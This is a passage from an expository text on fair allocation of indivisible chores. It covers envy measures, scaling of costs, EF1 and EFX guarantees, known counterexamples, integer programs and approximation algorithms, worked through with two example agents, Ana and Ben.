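Aleksandrov and colleagues also tried a "subjective" Gini index, which uses each agent's own values but also counts being better off than others as inequality. Minimising it can produce an allocation with envy even when an envy-free one exists. Suppose three agents each value one item at 9, one at 5 and one at 1, and each has a different favourite. Giving everybody their favourite would leave no envy, but the subjective Gini index is lowest when everybody has the item they value at 5.

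The envy index lies between 0 and 1 for goods. The index for chores can be as high as n − 1, because an agent assigned the only chore it minds envies every other agent by its total cost for all the chores. Each index has the same denominator for every allocation of a given set of items, so within one problem it ranks allocations exactly as the sum of pairwise envies does. The denominator helps with comparing problems of different sizes.

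### Conditions on a measure

Economists have also measured envy by how much the envied bundle would have to change before the envy stopped. In 1986 Chaudhuri used the factor by which an envied bundle of goods would have to shrink, and added up these factors over the envious pairs. When people share work instead of goods, the envied bundle would have to grow. If Ben bears 15 and would bear 5 in Ana's place, her workload would have to triple before he stopped envying her.

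Diamantaras and Thomson used the same factor in 1990 but looked only at the worst pair. They also applied it to allocations without envy, where it measures how much the other bundles could improve before envy began. As *Fair Allocation Rules* explains, the factor can therefore rank allocations that the no-envy test treats as equal.

With additive costs, the factor equals the ratio and has the same defect, since an empty bundle stays empty whatever it is multiplied by. Other costs raise a further difficulty, because one could equally measure envy by how much the envious agent's own workload would have to shrink, and Bosmans and Öztürk show that the two measures can rank allocations differently.

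Suppose d day shifts a month cost a worker d, but q night shifts cost q² because fatigue builds up. A worker with 4 night shifts bears a cost of 16 and envies a colleague with 4 day shifts, which would cost the worker 4. To end the envy, the worker's own load would have to shrink by a factor of 2, to 2 night shifts, or the colleague's would have to grow by a factor of 4, to 16 day shifts. If the worker had 12 day shifts instead, the factor would be 3 by either method. The 4 night shifts therefore cause less envy than the 12 day shifts if we measure envy by shrinking the worker's own load, but more if we measure it by enlarging the colleague's.

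Bosmans and Öztürk wrote down conditions that a measure of envy should meet and worked out which measures meet them. One condition is that the score is zero if nobody is envious and positive otherwise. Another, decomposability, requires that when a workforce is split into two departments, total envy equals the envy within each department plus the envy between them. Together, these two conditions imply that the score is a sum over pairs, which rules out the maximum over pairs because it isn't decomposable.

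Two more conditions concern a single pair. Betweenness requires envy to fall if the envious agent's bundle improves or the envied one gets worse, in the envious agent's eyes. Proportionality applies when one bundle is a multiple of the other, and requires envy to be smaller when the multiple is smaller. This is how the earlier measures fare:

| Measure | Zero only without envy | Decomposable | Betweenness | Proportionality |
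|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of envious pairs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sum of differences, including negative ones | No | Yes | Yes | In special cases |
| Sum of pairwise envies | Yes | Yes | Yes | In special cases |
| Chaudhuri | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diamantaras and Thomson | No | No | No | Yes |

No measure satisfies both betweenness and proportionality in general, as the shift workers show. A worker with 4 night shifts whose colleague has 2 bears a burden of 16 instead of 4, and so does a worker with 16 day shifts whose colleague has 4. Betweenness implies that envy depends only on how burdensome the two bundles are to the envious worker, so it must be equal in both cases. But proportionality requires it to differ, because the envious worker has twice as many shifts as the colleague in the first case and four times as many in the second.

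Bosmans and Öztürk keep betweenness but apply proportionality only to multiples of one reference bundle. If the reference is a day shift, their measure converts every workload into the number of day shifts that the worker would find equally burdensome. It then takes the ratio of these numbers for each pair, applies an increasing function to each ratio and adds up the results. If the function rises steeply enough, the score depends almost entirely on the worst pair, as it would if one took the maximum. Another version uses differences instead of ratios and allows amounts of zero, so it suits chores better. Both versions leave the choice of reference bundle open.

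### Comparing one person's envy with another's

If Ana does y and z and Ben does w and x, Ana has an envy of 4. If they exchange bundles, Ben has an envy of 6. Preferring the first allocation because 4 is less than 6 requires a common unit. The sum and the maximum therefore need one, but the no-envy test and a count of envious agents don't. Ratios don't need a common unit either, but adding Ana's ratio to Ben's assumes that having twice as much work as someone else is equally bad for both.

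The usual reply is to scale each agent's total to 1, as Li and colleagues do. Ana's costs for w, x, y and z become 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and Ben's become 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.4. The comparison then comes out the other way:

| Ana does | Ben does | Who is envious | Envy | Envy after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y, z | w, x | Ana | 7 − 3 = 4 | 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 |
| w, x | y, z | Ben | 13 − 7 = 6 | 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3 |

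Unscaled, it is better for Ana to take the heavier pair of chores. Scaled, it is better for Ben to take it.

Scaling each agent's costs does not affect envy-freeness or EF1, which compare an agent's costs only with each other, but a sum of different agents' costs depends on the scale. Researchers often treat scaling as harmless, and *Almost (Weighted) Proportional Allocations for Indivisible Chores* (2021) assumes it "without loss of generality". *Jealousy-freeness and other common properties in Fair Division of Mixed Manna* (2020) illustrates the distinction with four items. One agent values each item at 1, and the other values only the first item, also at 1. If the second agent gets that item and the first agent gets the rest, the first agent's value is 3 and the second's is 1. After scaling so that each agent values all four items at 1 in total, the first agent's value is 3/4 and the second's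 is still 1, so the second agent is now ahead.

Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects the reasons for scaling. Scaling removes arbitrary units and gives everybody an equal say. It also prevents a crude form of manipulation. If an organiser minimises unscaled total cost, an agent who reports enormous costs for every chore gets no work. After scaling, exaggerating every cost by the same factor has no effect, although an agent can still exaggerate some chores relative to others. Aziz also mentions the less principled reason that many mathematical guarantees can't be achieved without scaling. Some economists, following Lionel Robbins, object to comparing different people's welfare at all. Scaling doesn't meet this objection, because it also compares people's welfare.

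Scaling assumes that doing all the chores would be equally bad for everyone, so the result depends on which chores are on the list. If Ana and Ben had a fifth chore that cost Ana 10 and Ben nothing, her total would rise to 20 and her scaled cost for z would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, although z would be no easier for her. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019), which scales by average values, calls that choice natural but not the only possible one. It adds that no scaling is needed when people measure their costs in money and can pay each other.

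In *Fair Division by Contribution*, Bei, Lu and colleagues (2026) say that whether to rescale numbers depends on what they represent. Subjective preferences are meaningful only up to scaling, so rescaling them loses nothing, but productivity figures are objective, and rescaling them would erase real differences between agents. By the same reasoning, an organiser should leave Ana and Ben's figures alone if they are hours, and can scale them if they are private ratings of unpleasantness.

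## Testing whether envy can be removed or nearly removed

Before minimising envy, it helps to know whether an envy-free allocation exists. Of the sixteen ways to divide the chores between Ana and Ben, exactly one is envy-free, with Ana doing w and z and Ben doing x and y. There is probably no fast general test for large problems, so much of the research concerns two weaker standards, EF1 and EFX.

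### Why the test is hard

The Partition problem, which is NP-hard, asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with the same sum. It becomes a question about envy if each number represents a chore that costs each of two agents that amount. The agent with the costlier bundle envies the other, so an allocation is envy-free exactly when the two sums are equal. A fast test for whether an envy-free allocation exists would therefore also solve Partition fast.

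Two agents could avoid envy if they both had Ana's costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. They could not if they both had Ben's costs of 3, 4, 5 and 8, because no group of these numbers adds up to 10, which is half their total.

This argument leaves open the possibility of a fast test when costs are small, because Partition is hard only when the numbers are enormous. With small numbers, one can solve it by going through the chores in turn and keeping a list of all the sums reachable so far. If costs are in whole minutes and the chores take up to a week in total, the list never has more than about 10,000 entries. But in *On Approximate Envy-Freeness for Indivisible Chores and Mixed Resources*, Bhaskar, Sricharan and Vaish (2020) proved that for larger groups the test is NP-hard even when every chore costs every agent either 0 or 1. The difficulty then comes from the pattern of who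 minds which chores. An EFX allocation always exists for such costs, so under this slightly weaker standard there is no need to test for existence.

### Random costs

Worst cases may be rare. *Asymptotic Fair Division* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2025) studies chore allocation when each agent's cost for each chore is an independent random draw from the same distribution. If there are at least twice as many chores as agents, the probability that an envy-free allocation exists approaches 1 as the number of agents grows, and a fast algorithm finds one. If there are fewer than about 1.13 chores per agent, the probability approaches 0. The results don't settle the range in between.

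Having too few chores makes envy hard to avoid, most clearly when there are exactly as many chores as agents. Each agent must then do exactly one, because the others would envy anyone who did nothing. Nobody is envious only if each agent has the chore it minds least, and in a large group some agents will almost certainly have the same favourite. A few extra chores don't solve this, because whoever does a shared favourite must also do another chore to avoid being envied, and there are too few extra chores to pair with all the shared favourites.

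When there are very many chores, the minimum-cost allocation is very likely to be envy-free, in which case removing envy does not raise the total cost. With fewer chores, the algorithm first gives everyone the same number, then gives any left over to agents whose bundles suit them so well that they can take one more without becoming envious. This last step has no equivalent for goods, because an extra good might make others envy the recipient, so random instances with goods can need more items per agent.

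The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Real agents tend to agree that the night shift is worse than the day shift, and some, like Ana, have lower costs for everything. If the random costs were the same for every agent, an envy-free allocation would need bundles with exactly equal costs, which has probability zero when the costs are continuous. The result is most reassuring for large groups whose members dislike different things.

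### EF1 and EFX as limits on envy

In symbols, an allocation is EF1 if, for every pair of agents i and j where i has at least one chore, some chore g in i's bundle satisfies

c_i(A_i without g) ≤ c_i(A_j).

An allocation is EF1 if, whenever agent i envies another agent, i's bundle contains some chore g whose removal would end that envy. It is EFX if this holds for every chore g in i's bundle. With additive costs, removing g lowers i's cost by c_i(g), so both conditions limit the amount of envy. An agent's envy is at most its cost for the worst chore in its bundle under EF1, and at most its cost for the least costly one under EFX.

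EFX also limits the ratio between an agent's cost and the cost it would bear in anyone else's place. If the agent has k chores, the least costly one accounts for at most 1/k of its cost, so the ratio is at most k/(k − 1), which is 2 with two chores and about 1.11 with ten. EF1 sets no such limit. It allows an agent with one chore that costs 100 and another that costs 1 to envy somebody whose only chore costs 1, although the agent's burden is 101 times as large. Neither standard limits the envy of an agent with a single chore, since removing that chore leaves nothing.

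For Ana and Ben, the standards compare as follows:

| Requirement | Allocations that meet it | Lowest total cost | Ana does | Ben does | Ana's envy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 10 | w, x, y, z | nothing | 10 |
| EF1 | 9 | 12 | w, x, z | y | 4 |
| EFX | 4 | 14 | w, z | x, y | 0 |
| Envy-free | 1 | 14 | w, z | x, y | 0 |

In the cheapest EF1 allocation, Ana bears a cost of 7 and would bear 3 in Ben's place. Without z she would also bear 3, so her envy is as large as EF1 allows. The allocation isn't EFX, because without w she would still bear 6. No EF1 allocation is cheaper, because the only allocation with a total below 12 gives Ana everything. If Ben's one chore were w or x instead of y, Ana would envy him even without z.

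Two EFX allocations have the lowest total cost, 14. One is the envy-free allocation, and in the other Ana does x and z and has an envy of 2. Requiring only EFX therefore does not lower the total cost here. With more agents, finding the lowest-cost EFX allocation is itself a computational problem.

### Taking turns

Round robin is the simplest way to reach EF1 when costs are additive. The agents take turns in a fixed order, and each picks the remaining chore that costs it least.

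This works because, for any two agents A and B, B picks a chore after each of A's picks, except possibly the last, and before A picks again. That chore was still available when A chose, so A's own pick was no worse for A. Pairing the picks in this way shows that A's bundle, without its last chore, is no worse for A than B's bundle would be.

If Ana goes first, she takes w, Ben takes x, Ana takes y and Ben takes z. Ben bears 12 and would bear 8 in Ana's place, but without z he would bear only 4. The total cost is 16. If Ben goes first, he gets w and y, Ana gets x and z, and the total is 14. Both results also happen to be EFX, but neither is the cheapest EF1 allocation, because nobody considers total cost when picking.

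### Swapping along cycles

The pick-by-pick comparison behind round robin works only with additive costs. An alternative method hands out the chores one at a time, always to an agent who currently envies nobody. That agent may become envious, but removing the new chore would end the envy, so the allocation remains EF1.

The difficulty comes when everyone envies someone. There must then be a circle of agents in which each envies the next, and the obvious remedy is for each to take the next one's bundle. This works for goods, and earlier research had claimed that it works for chores too. Bhaskar and colleagues found a counterexample, in which three agents have divided six chores into three pairs:

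| | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | **1 + 3** | 4 + 0 | 2 + 1 |
| Agent 2 | 2 + 2 | **1 + 3** | 2 + 1 |
| Agent 3 | 1 + 1 | 3 + 3 | **1 + 10** |

The bold entries show which chores each agent has. Agent 3 bears 11 and would bear 2 in agent 1's place. The allocation is still EF1, because without the chore that costs 10, agent 3 would bear only 1. Agents 2 and 3 envy each other, so suppose they swap. Agent 3's cost falls to 6, but it now comes from two chores that cost 3 each. Removing either leaves 3, which is more than the 2 that agent 3 would bear in agent 1's place, so the allocation is no longer EF1.

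Yet the swap improved the allocation, lowering the total cost from 19 to 13 and changing the envy vector from (1, 1, 9) to (1, 0, 4). The allocation was EF1 before the swap only because agent 3 had a chore so bad that disregarding it removed a lot of envy. An EF1 allocation can therefore have more envy than one that fails the test, so EF1 is a poor substitute for an envy score.

The method can be repaired by swapping bundles only along cycles in which each agent points to the bundle it likes best. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) explains that each agent in such a cycle receives the bundle of an agent it envies most. It then envies nobody and can take the next chore, while the envy of agents outside the cycle is no harder to eliminate by removing a chore than before. In the example, agents 1 and 3 swap instead, which leaves them with costs of 3 and 2 and no envy. Bhaskar and colleagues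 proved that this method always reaches EF1 quickly, as long as an extra chore never lowers an agent's cost.

### Combining EF1 with Pareto optimality

An EF1 allocation can be wasteful, but when costs are additive, some EF1 allocation is always Pareto-optimal. This follows from Mahara's 2025 result on weighted EF1, which settled an open question for chores. For goods with additive values, maximising the product of the agents' values gives an allocation that is both EF1 and Pareto-optimal, but nobody has found a similar formula for chores.

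The proof uses the fact that minimising a weighted total cost gives a Pareto-optimal allocation. The price of a chore is the lowest weighted cost that any agent has for it, and a minimising allocation gives each chore to an agent whose weighted cost equals that price. Each of an agent's own chores therefore costs the agent the chore's price divided by the agent's weight, and any other chore would cost the agent at least its price divided by that weight. If an agent's bundle without one chore has a price no higher than another agent's bundle, it also costs the first agent no more than the other bundle would. So it is enough to find a minimising allocation that is EF1 in terms of prices.

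Ana and Ben show how to choose the weights. With a weight of 2 for Ana and 1 for Ben, the weighted costs and prices are:

| | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, weighted | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Ben, weighted | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Price | 2 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

At these weights, Ana must do w and Ben must do y, but either of them can do x and z. If Ana does z and Ben does x, her bundle is priced at 10 and his at 9, so Ben has no cause for envy. If Ana does x and Ben does z, her bundle is priced at 6 and his at 13, so Ana has no cause for envy. If Ana's weight were slightly lower, she would have to do w, x and z, and if it were slightly higher, she would do only w.

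Mahara uses the Knaster–Kuratowski–Mazurkiewicz lemma, which is related to the fixed-point theorems used in economics, to show that such a tipping point exists for any number of agents. At these weights, each agent has some minimising allocation in which it envies nobody in terms of prices. This allocation may differ between agents, so a step-by-step procedure searches the minimising allocations for a single one that is EF1. (The proof first alters the costs very slightly to avoid ties.) For Ana and Ben, both allocations above qualify, and the first is the envy-free one.

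The lemma guarantees that the weights exist but doesn't provide a fast way to find them. Mahara gives a fast algorithm for any fixed number of agents, and the general case is open.

### Shared routes

The guarantee depends on additive costs. *Fair Distribution of Delivery Orders* (Hosseini, Narang and Wąs, 2023) gives an example with two drivers and seven addresses, a to g. One road from the depot leads only to a. The other leads to b, where a side road goes to c and the main road continues past d, e and f to g. Each stretch of road between neighbouring points has length 1, and a driver's cost is the length of road covered, not counting the return trip.

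Whoever delivers to g passes d, e and f on the way, so Pareto optimality requires the same driver to serve all four, at a cost of 5. The other driver serves at most a, b and c, at a cost of 3. Dropping g would reduce the first driver's cost only to 4, which is still more than 3. Dropping any other address would not reduce it at all, so no allocation is both EF1 and Pareto-optimal.

EF1 on its own is still possible. One driver can take a, b and f at a cost of 5, and the other can take c, d, e and g at a cost of 6. Both drivers are worse off than with costs of 3 and 5, and the only gain is that the allocation satisfies EF1, so a dispatcher would find it hard to justify.

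Allowing more than one chore to be set aside doesn't always help. Suppose there are two errands in the same town. The first agent drives there once, at a cost of 1, whether it does one errand or both, while the second pays a courier 1 for each. If the first agent does either errand, Pareto optimality requires it to do both, and removing one doesn't save the trip. If the second does both, removing one still leaves it with a cost of 1, while the first agent bears nothing. With more errands, the problem remains unless all of them are set aside. Chandramouleeswaran and Nimbhorkar (2026), in *Approximate Envy-Freeness and Pareto Optimality Beyond Additivity*, report that no approximate version of the guarantee is possible for such pairs of agents.

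### An instance with no EFX allocation

EFX avoids the main weakness of EF1, since one terrible chore can't excuse a lot of envy. Ioannis Caragiannis of Aarhus University calls it "the property that we have that is closest to fairness" in Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026). Whether an EFX allocation of chores always exists under additive costs was a long-standing question. Wentao He and Biaoshuai Tao answered it in *EFX for Additive Chores* with an instance that has four agents and thirteen chores:

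| | Three A chores | Five B chores | Five C chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 2 | 20 each | 1 each | 7 each |
| Agents 3 and 4 | 20 each | 7 each | 1 each |

All the chores together cost each agent 100, so at least one bundle would cost that agent 25 or less. In an EFX allocation, an agent's own bundle without its least costly chore must therefore cost the agent at most 25.

The proof first shows that nobody can have two A chores. An agent with all three, or with two and something else, would still bear a cost of at least 40 after losing its least costly chore. An agent with two A chores and nothing else would bear 20 after losing one, so each of the other three bundles would have to cost it at least 20. Those bundles cost it 60 in total, so each would have to cost exactly 20. One of them would be the last A chore alone. The other two would have to contain all five chores that cost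 the agent 7, so one would contain at least three of them and cost at least 21.

So three agents have one A chore each and the fourth has none. By symmetry, we can assume that agent 1 has none. Agent 1's bundle must then cost every agent at least 20. Suppose it cost agent 3, for example, less than that. Agent 3 could then have only its A chore, because if it had more, removing any other chore would still leave it with a cost of at least 20. The other two agents with A chores could have at most one more chore each, or they would envy agent 3 too much. Agent 1 would be left with at least eight of the ten B and C chores, which would cost it at least 25 even after removing the least costly one, while agent 3's bundle would cost it only 20. The same reasoning applies to agents 2 and 4, and agent 1 has the same costs as agent 2, so the bound holds for agent 1 too.

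Agent 1's bundle needs at least three B chores and three C chores to cost both kinds of agent at least 20. Two B chores and all five C chores, for example, would cost agents 3 and 4 only 19. Agent 1 therefore bears a cost of at least 24, or 23 without its least costly chore, so each of the other bundles must cost it at least 23. Each already contains an A chore and needs to cost agent 1 at least 3 more. The B chores can't make up this difference, because at most two are left and they cost agent 1 only 1 each. Each of the three bundles therefore needs a C chore, but at most two of those are left.

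The absence of an EFX allocation doesn't mean that envy has to be large. In one allocation, agent 1 gets three B chores and three C chores, agent 2 gets an A chore and the other two B chores, and agents 3 and 4 each get an A chore and a C chore. Agent 1 bears a cost of 24 and would bear 22 in agent 2's place, which is an envy of 2 where EFX would have allowed 1. No other agent is envious. A planner who measured envy would probably be happy with this allocation.

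He and Tao extend the example to any larger number of agents. For every number of agents from four upwards, they also construct an instance in which every chore costs each agent one of two positive amounts and no EFX allocation is Pareto optimal. With four agents and two such cost levels, an EFX allocation always exists, so in the four-agent instance one must choose between EFX and Pareto optimality.

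Akrami, Mayorov and colleagues (2026), in *A Counterexample to EFX*, used a computer search to find a case with three agents and eight goods in which no EFX allocation exists. The agents' values in that case are not additive, and it is still not known whether an EFX allocation of goods always exists when values are additive.

### Where EFX survives

Two agents with additive costs can reach EFX if one splits the chores into two bundles as equal as possible by its own costs and the other chooses a bundle. If Ana divides, she can put w and z in one bundle and x and y in the other, each costing her 5. Ben takes x and y, which gives the envy-free allocation.

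The general question is open for three agents. Earlier work had shown that an EFX allocation exists whenever there are at most twice as many chores as agents, which covers six chores. Zhang (2026), in *EFX Allocations for Three Agents and Seven or Eight Chores*, extended this to eight with a computer-assisted proof. Seven chores can be allocated in 2,187 ways. Zhang treated the 21 costs as unknowns and wrote down, for each allocation, the condition that it fails EFX. Using two independent solvers, Zhang showed that no set of costs satisfies all the conditions at once, so an EFX allocation always exists. This approach was too slow for eight chores, so Zhang first dealt by hand with cases in which two agents have the same least costly chore. In those cases, one can remove that chore, find an EFX allocation of the other seven and put it back.

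For larger groups, researchers have relaxed EFX by a factor. An allocation is λ-EFX if

c_i(A_i without g) ≤ λ × c_i(A_j)

for all agents i and j and every chore g in i's bundle. Ordinary EFX is the case λ = 1. Ana and Ben's cheapest EF1 allocation is exactly 2-EFX, since Ana would bear 6 without w and Ben's chore would cost her 3.

Garg and Murhekar (2025), in *Existence of 2-EFX Allocations of Chores*, proved that a 2-EFX allocation always exists for additive costs. They start from the kind of allocation that Mahara found and look for agents whose envy is still too great. Each such agent has one heavy chore and some light ones. It gives the heavy chore to the agent it envies most and takes that agent's entire bundle in return. The recipient now has a single chore, so it satisfies EFX. The envious agent now has its light chores and the bundle it liked best. The starting allocation ensures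 that the light chores cost it no more than that bundle, so its total cost is at most twice that of the least costly alternative. If the swaps are done in the right order, at most one is needed per agent.

Because the starting allocation comes from Mahara's proof, there is no known fast way to compute it for large groups. Until November 2026, the best fast algorithm guaranteed only a factor of 3n² − n for n agents, which is 290 for ten. That month, two independent papers reduced the factor to a constant just above 3 for any number of agents: Murhekar's *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Constant-Factor EFX Allocations of Chores*, and Qin, Fang and colleagues' *Polynomial-Time Approximate EFX for Chores via Flow and Matching*.

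Both methods use a model of a market in which chores pay wages and each agent has to earn the same amount. A very unpleasant chore could pay so much that several agents would earn their whole income from parts of it, but an indivisible chore can go to only one agent. The methods therefore cap how much any chore can pay. They compute an approximate solution to this market, round the fractional shares so that each chore goes to one agent, and then swap chores between agents to reduce the remaining envy.

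The lowest factor that can be guaranteed is unknown. Qin and colleagues give an instance with four agents and ten chores in which no allocation does better than 1.1, so the best possible guarantee for additive costs lies between 1.1 and 2. *A Note on EFX Inapproximability for Chores* (Christoforidis, 2026) uses an instance with 255 agents and 764 chores to show that no factor below 2 is possible for some non-additive costs.

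A factor of 2 is a loose standard when there are many small chores. If two agents share seven identical chores, a split of five and two is 2-EFX, because removing one chore from the five leaves four, which is twice two, but it isn't EF1. Round robin would split them four and three. With a few heavy chores, 2-EFX can be the stricter standard, because EF1 disregards one chore, which may make up most of an agent's burden. A planner can require both standards, but an allocation that meets them may not be the one with the least envy.

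## Computing an allocation with the least envy

EF1 and EFX limit envy without minimising it. A planner who has chosen an envy score can search for an allocation with the lowest score, which always exists because the number of allocations is finite. Suppose for now that total cost doesn't matter.

### Why the envy difference resists approximation

When an exact answer takes too long to find, computer scientists often look for a fast method with a guaranteed factor. A factor of 2 means that the result never has more than twice the least possible envy. If envy is measured as a difference, no fast method can guarantee any factor unless P = NP. Any multiple of zero is zero, so such a method would have to find an envy-free allocation whenever one existed, and would therefore solve Partition. In *On Approximately Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods*, Lipton, Markakis and colleagues (2004) made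 this argument for the largest pairwise envy, and it also applies to the sum and to the number of envious agents.

Their paper is about goods, but with two agents the problem is the same for chores. Treating Ana's and Ben's costs as values and swapping their bundles leaves each with exactly as much envy as before. The largest envy is also the same for goods and chores when any number of agents have identical costs, because it is then the gap between the most and least costly bundles. Results about goods therefore carry over to chores in both cases, and so does the Partition argument, which needs only two identical agents.

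Lipton and colleagues found that adding 1 to the score, so that it can never be zero, barely helps. For m items and any constant c, no fast method can guarantee a factor of 2^(m^c) unless P = NP. The easiest guarantee comes from EF1, which keeps envy below the cost α of the worst single chore and so gives a factor of 1 + α. This factor is acceptable when chores cost a few hours each, but useless when the costs are numbers with hundreds of digits.

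Costs that are not additive are harder still, even for a computer with unlimited speed, because finding out what bundles cost requires asking the agents. Suppose that any bundle with fewer than half of the chores costs an agent 0 and any bundle with more than half costs 1. When the chores are split into equal halves, one half costs the agent 0 and the other costs 1. Two such agents can avoid envy only if, for some equal split, they disagree about which half costs 0. With 40 chores there are about 69 billion equal splits, and the agents may disagree about only one. Lipton and colleagues proved that the number of questions needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of items, whether or not P = NP.

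The envy ratio, c_i(A_i)/c_i(A_j), avoids the difficulty with zero. Ratios below 1 count as 1, so the best value is 1, and a method can come within 1% of the optimum without determining whether an envy-free allocation exists. If two bundles cost an agent 1,001 and 1,000, for example, the ratio is 1.001, which is within 1% of the best value. Lipton and colleagues considered the ratio the more suitable objective for this reason. But comparing a bundle that has a cost with an empty one gives an infinite ratio, which can lead to a poor choice of allocation.

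### The integer program

A solver may still handle the case at hand. With the same 0-or-1 variables as before, x_ig for agent i and chore g, the program for the largest envy is:

minimise E, subject to

- Σ_i x_ig = 1 for every chore g
- E ≥ Σ_g c_i(g)(x_ig − x_jg) for every pair of different agents i and j
- E ≥ 0, and every x_ig is 0 or 1.

The right-hand side of the second condition is i's envy of j, c_i(A_i) − c_i(A_j), so E can't be lower than anybody's envy, and minimising E makes it equal to the largest envy. The problem for Ana and Ben has nine variables, and the solver returns E = 0 with Ana doing w and z. With ten agents and 100 chores, there are 1,001 variables, 100 conditions of the first kind and 90 of the second.

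The other scores need small changes:

| Score | Extra variables | Conditions | Minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of each agent's largest envy | e_i ≥ 0 per agent | e_i ≥ Σ_g c_i(g)(x_ig − x_jg) for all j | Σ_i e_i |
| Sum of all pairwise envies | e_ij ≥ 0 per pair | e_ij ≥ Σ_g c_i(g)(x_ig − x_jg) | Σ_i Σ_j e_ij |
| Number of envious agents | y_i, 0 or 1, per agent | Σ_g c_i(g)(x_ig − x_jg) ≤ C_i y_i for all j | Σ_i y_i |

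Here C_i is agent i's cost for all the chores together, which is the largest its envy can be. If y_i is 0, agent i must have no envy, and if y_i is 1, the condition has no effect.

An ordered weighted average is less straightforward, because the weights belong to positions in the sorted envy vector and the solver doesn't know the order in advance. Shams and colleagues use a device due to Ogryczak. The sum of the k largest envies equals the lowest possible value of

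k r_k + Σ_i b_ik, where b_ik ≥ e_i − r_k and b_ik ≥ 0.

The number r_k is a threshold that the solver may choose freely, and b_ik is the amount by which agent i's envy exceeds it. For the envy vector (4, 1, 0) and k = 2, a threshold of 1 gives 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, which is indeed 4 + 1. A threshold of 2 gives 4 + 2 = 6, so the solver would not choose it. These sums are the entries of the Lorenz vector, so the earlier formula for the average turns the objective into

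Σ_k (α_k − α_{k+1})(k r_k + Σ_i b_ik), with α_{n+1} = 0.

The technique works only if the weights never increase from one position to the next. Otherwise some multiplier α_k − α_{k+1} would be negative, and the solver could improve the score without limit by raising a threshold.

Shams and colleagues solved all 3,535 problems in their Spliddit data to optimality, with a limit of one minute each. On random problems, the average time rose from 0.02 seconds for 5 agents and 7 goods to between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds for 10 agents and 12 goods, depending on the weights. One reason for such growth is that solvers start from the version of the program that allows fractions. This version always has an optimum of 0, because giving every agent an equal part of every chore removes all envy. The solver therefore has to determine how much envy is unavoidable by ruling out whole-number allocations.

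The program also relies on agents reporting their costs truthfully. Lipton and colleagues proved that any method that always minimises envy will sometimes let an agent gain by misreporting its costs. In the chore version of their example, two agents have two large chores and 100 tiny ones. The large chores cost the first agent 0.45 and 0.35 and the second agent 0.35 and 0.45, and each tiny chore costs either agent 0.002. In every envy-free allocation, each agent does the large chore it minds less, along with 25 to 75 of the tiny ones, so one of them has at least 50 tiny chores. That agent can exaggerate the cost of its large chore until its bundle appears to be more than half of the work, and the method then has to give it fewer tiny chores.

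### Largest chore first

If all agents have the same costs, there is a simple alternative to a solver. Sort the chores from largest to smallest and give each in turn to the agent with the lowest load so far. Suppose two agents have chores that cost 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3:

| Chore | Goes to | First agent's load | Second agent's load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | First | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | Second | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Second | 5 | 7 |
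| 3 | First | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | Second | 8 | 10 |

The rule gives loads of 8 and 10, an envy of 2, although splitting the chores into 5 + 4 and 3 + 3 + 3 would give loads of 9 and 9 and no envy. The envy ratio is 1.25, and Lipton and colleagues cite a 1984 proof by Coffman and Langston that the rule's ratio is never more than 1.4 times the best possible. The rule's allocation also always satisfies EFX, because the last chore an agent receives is the smallest in its bundle and the agent had the lowest load just before receiving it, so removing that chore would end any envy.

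Lipton and colleagues showed that when costs are identical, a fast method can get as close to the best ratio as one likes. Their method rounds the large chores to a limited set of sizes and replaces the small ones with blocks of equal size. This limits the kinds of bundle, and an integer program finds how many agents should get each kind. The method is fast only in the technical sense, since their proof allows for over 300,000 different chore sizes to come within 10% of the optimum.

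*Approximation Schemes for k-Subset Sum Ratio and k-way Number Partitioning Ratio* (Kanellopoulos, Mitropoulos and colleagues, 2025) gives a much faster scheme for a fixed number of agents. With three agents, m chores and a permitted error of ε, its running time grows as m^6/ε², compared with m^37/ε^18 for the best earlier bound, which comes from a method that also handles differing costs. With 100 chores, m^6 is still a trillion, so a planner would do better to try a solver first.

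Kanellopoulos and colleagues also show that minimising the ratio can give a different allocation from minimising the difference. Suppose four agents share chores that cost 16, 16, 18, 20, 24, 27, 29 and 40. Loads of 40, 49, 50 and 51 have the smallest difference, 11, and a ratio of 1.275. Loads of 44, 45, 45 and 56 have a difference of 12 but a slightly lower ratio, 1.273. Schedulers often use a third objective, minimising the largest load. If three agents share chores that cost 1, 2, 3 and 10, one of them must bear at least 10. Loads of 1, 5 and 10 therefore minimise the largest load, although loads of 3, 3 and 10 would reduce the largest envy from 9 to 7.

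The rule can be adapted to agents who rank the chores in the same order of cost but disagree on the costs themselves. *Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* (2017) presents an algorithm that also allocates such chores from costliest to least costly, using the earlier method of swapping bundles along cycles of envy and giving the next chore to an agent who envies nobody.

Ana and Ben both rank the chores z, y, x, w, from most to least costly. If Ana starts with z, she envies Ben, so he takes y. She still envies him, since z costs her 4 and y would cost her 3, so he also takes x. Now he envies her, so she takes w, which gives the envy-free allocation. If Ben starts with z instead, the same steps leave him with z and w and an envy of 2, so it is worth trying more than one starting order.

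### Differing costs

*Envy-Ratio and Average-Nash Social Welfare Optimization in Multiagent Resource Allocation* (Nguyen and Rothe, 2013) proves three results about the envy ratio of goods when agents' valuations differ, two of which carry over to chores.

For any fixed number of agents, a fast method can come as close to the best ratio as one likes. It uses dynamic programming, going through the items one at a time and keeping a table of what each agent's bundle could be worth to every agent. Entries that are almost equal are merged. For chores, the table is the same but the final ratio is inverted. With n agents, each entry contains n² numbers, which is why the exponents above are so large.

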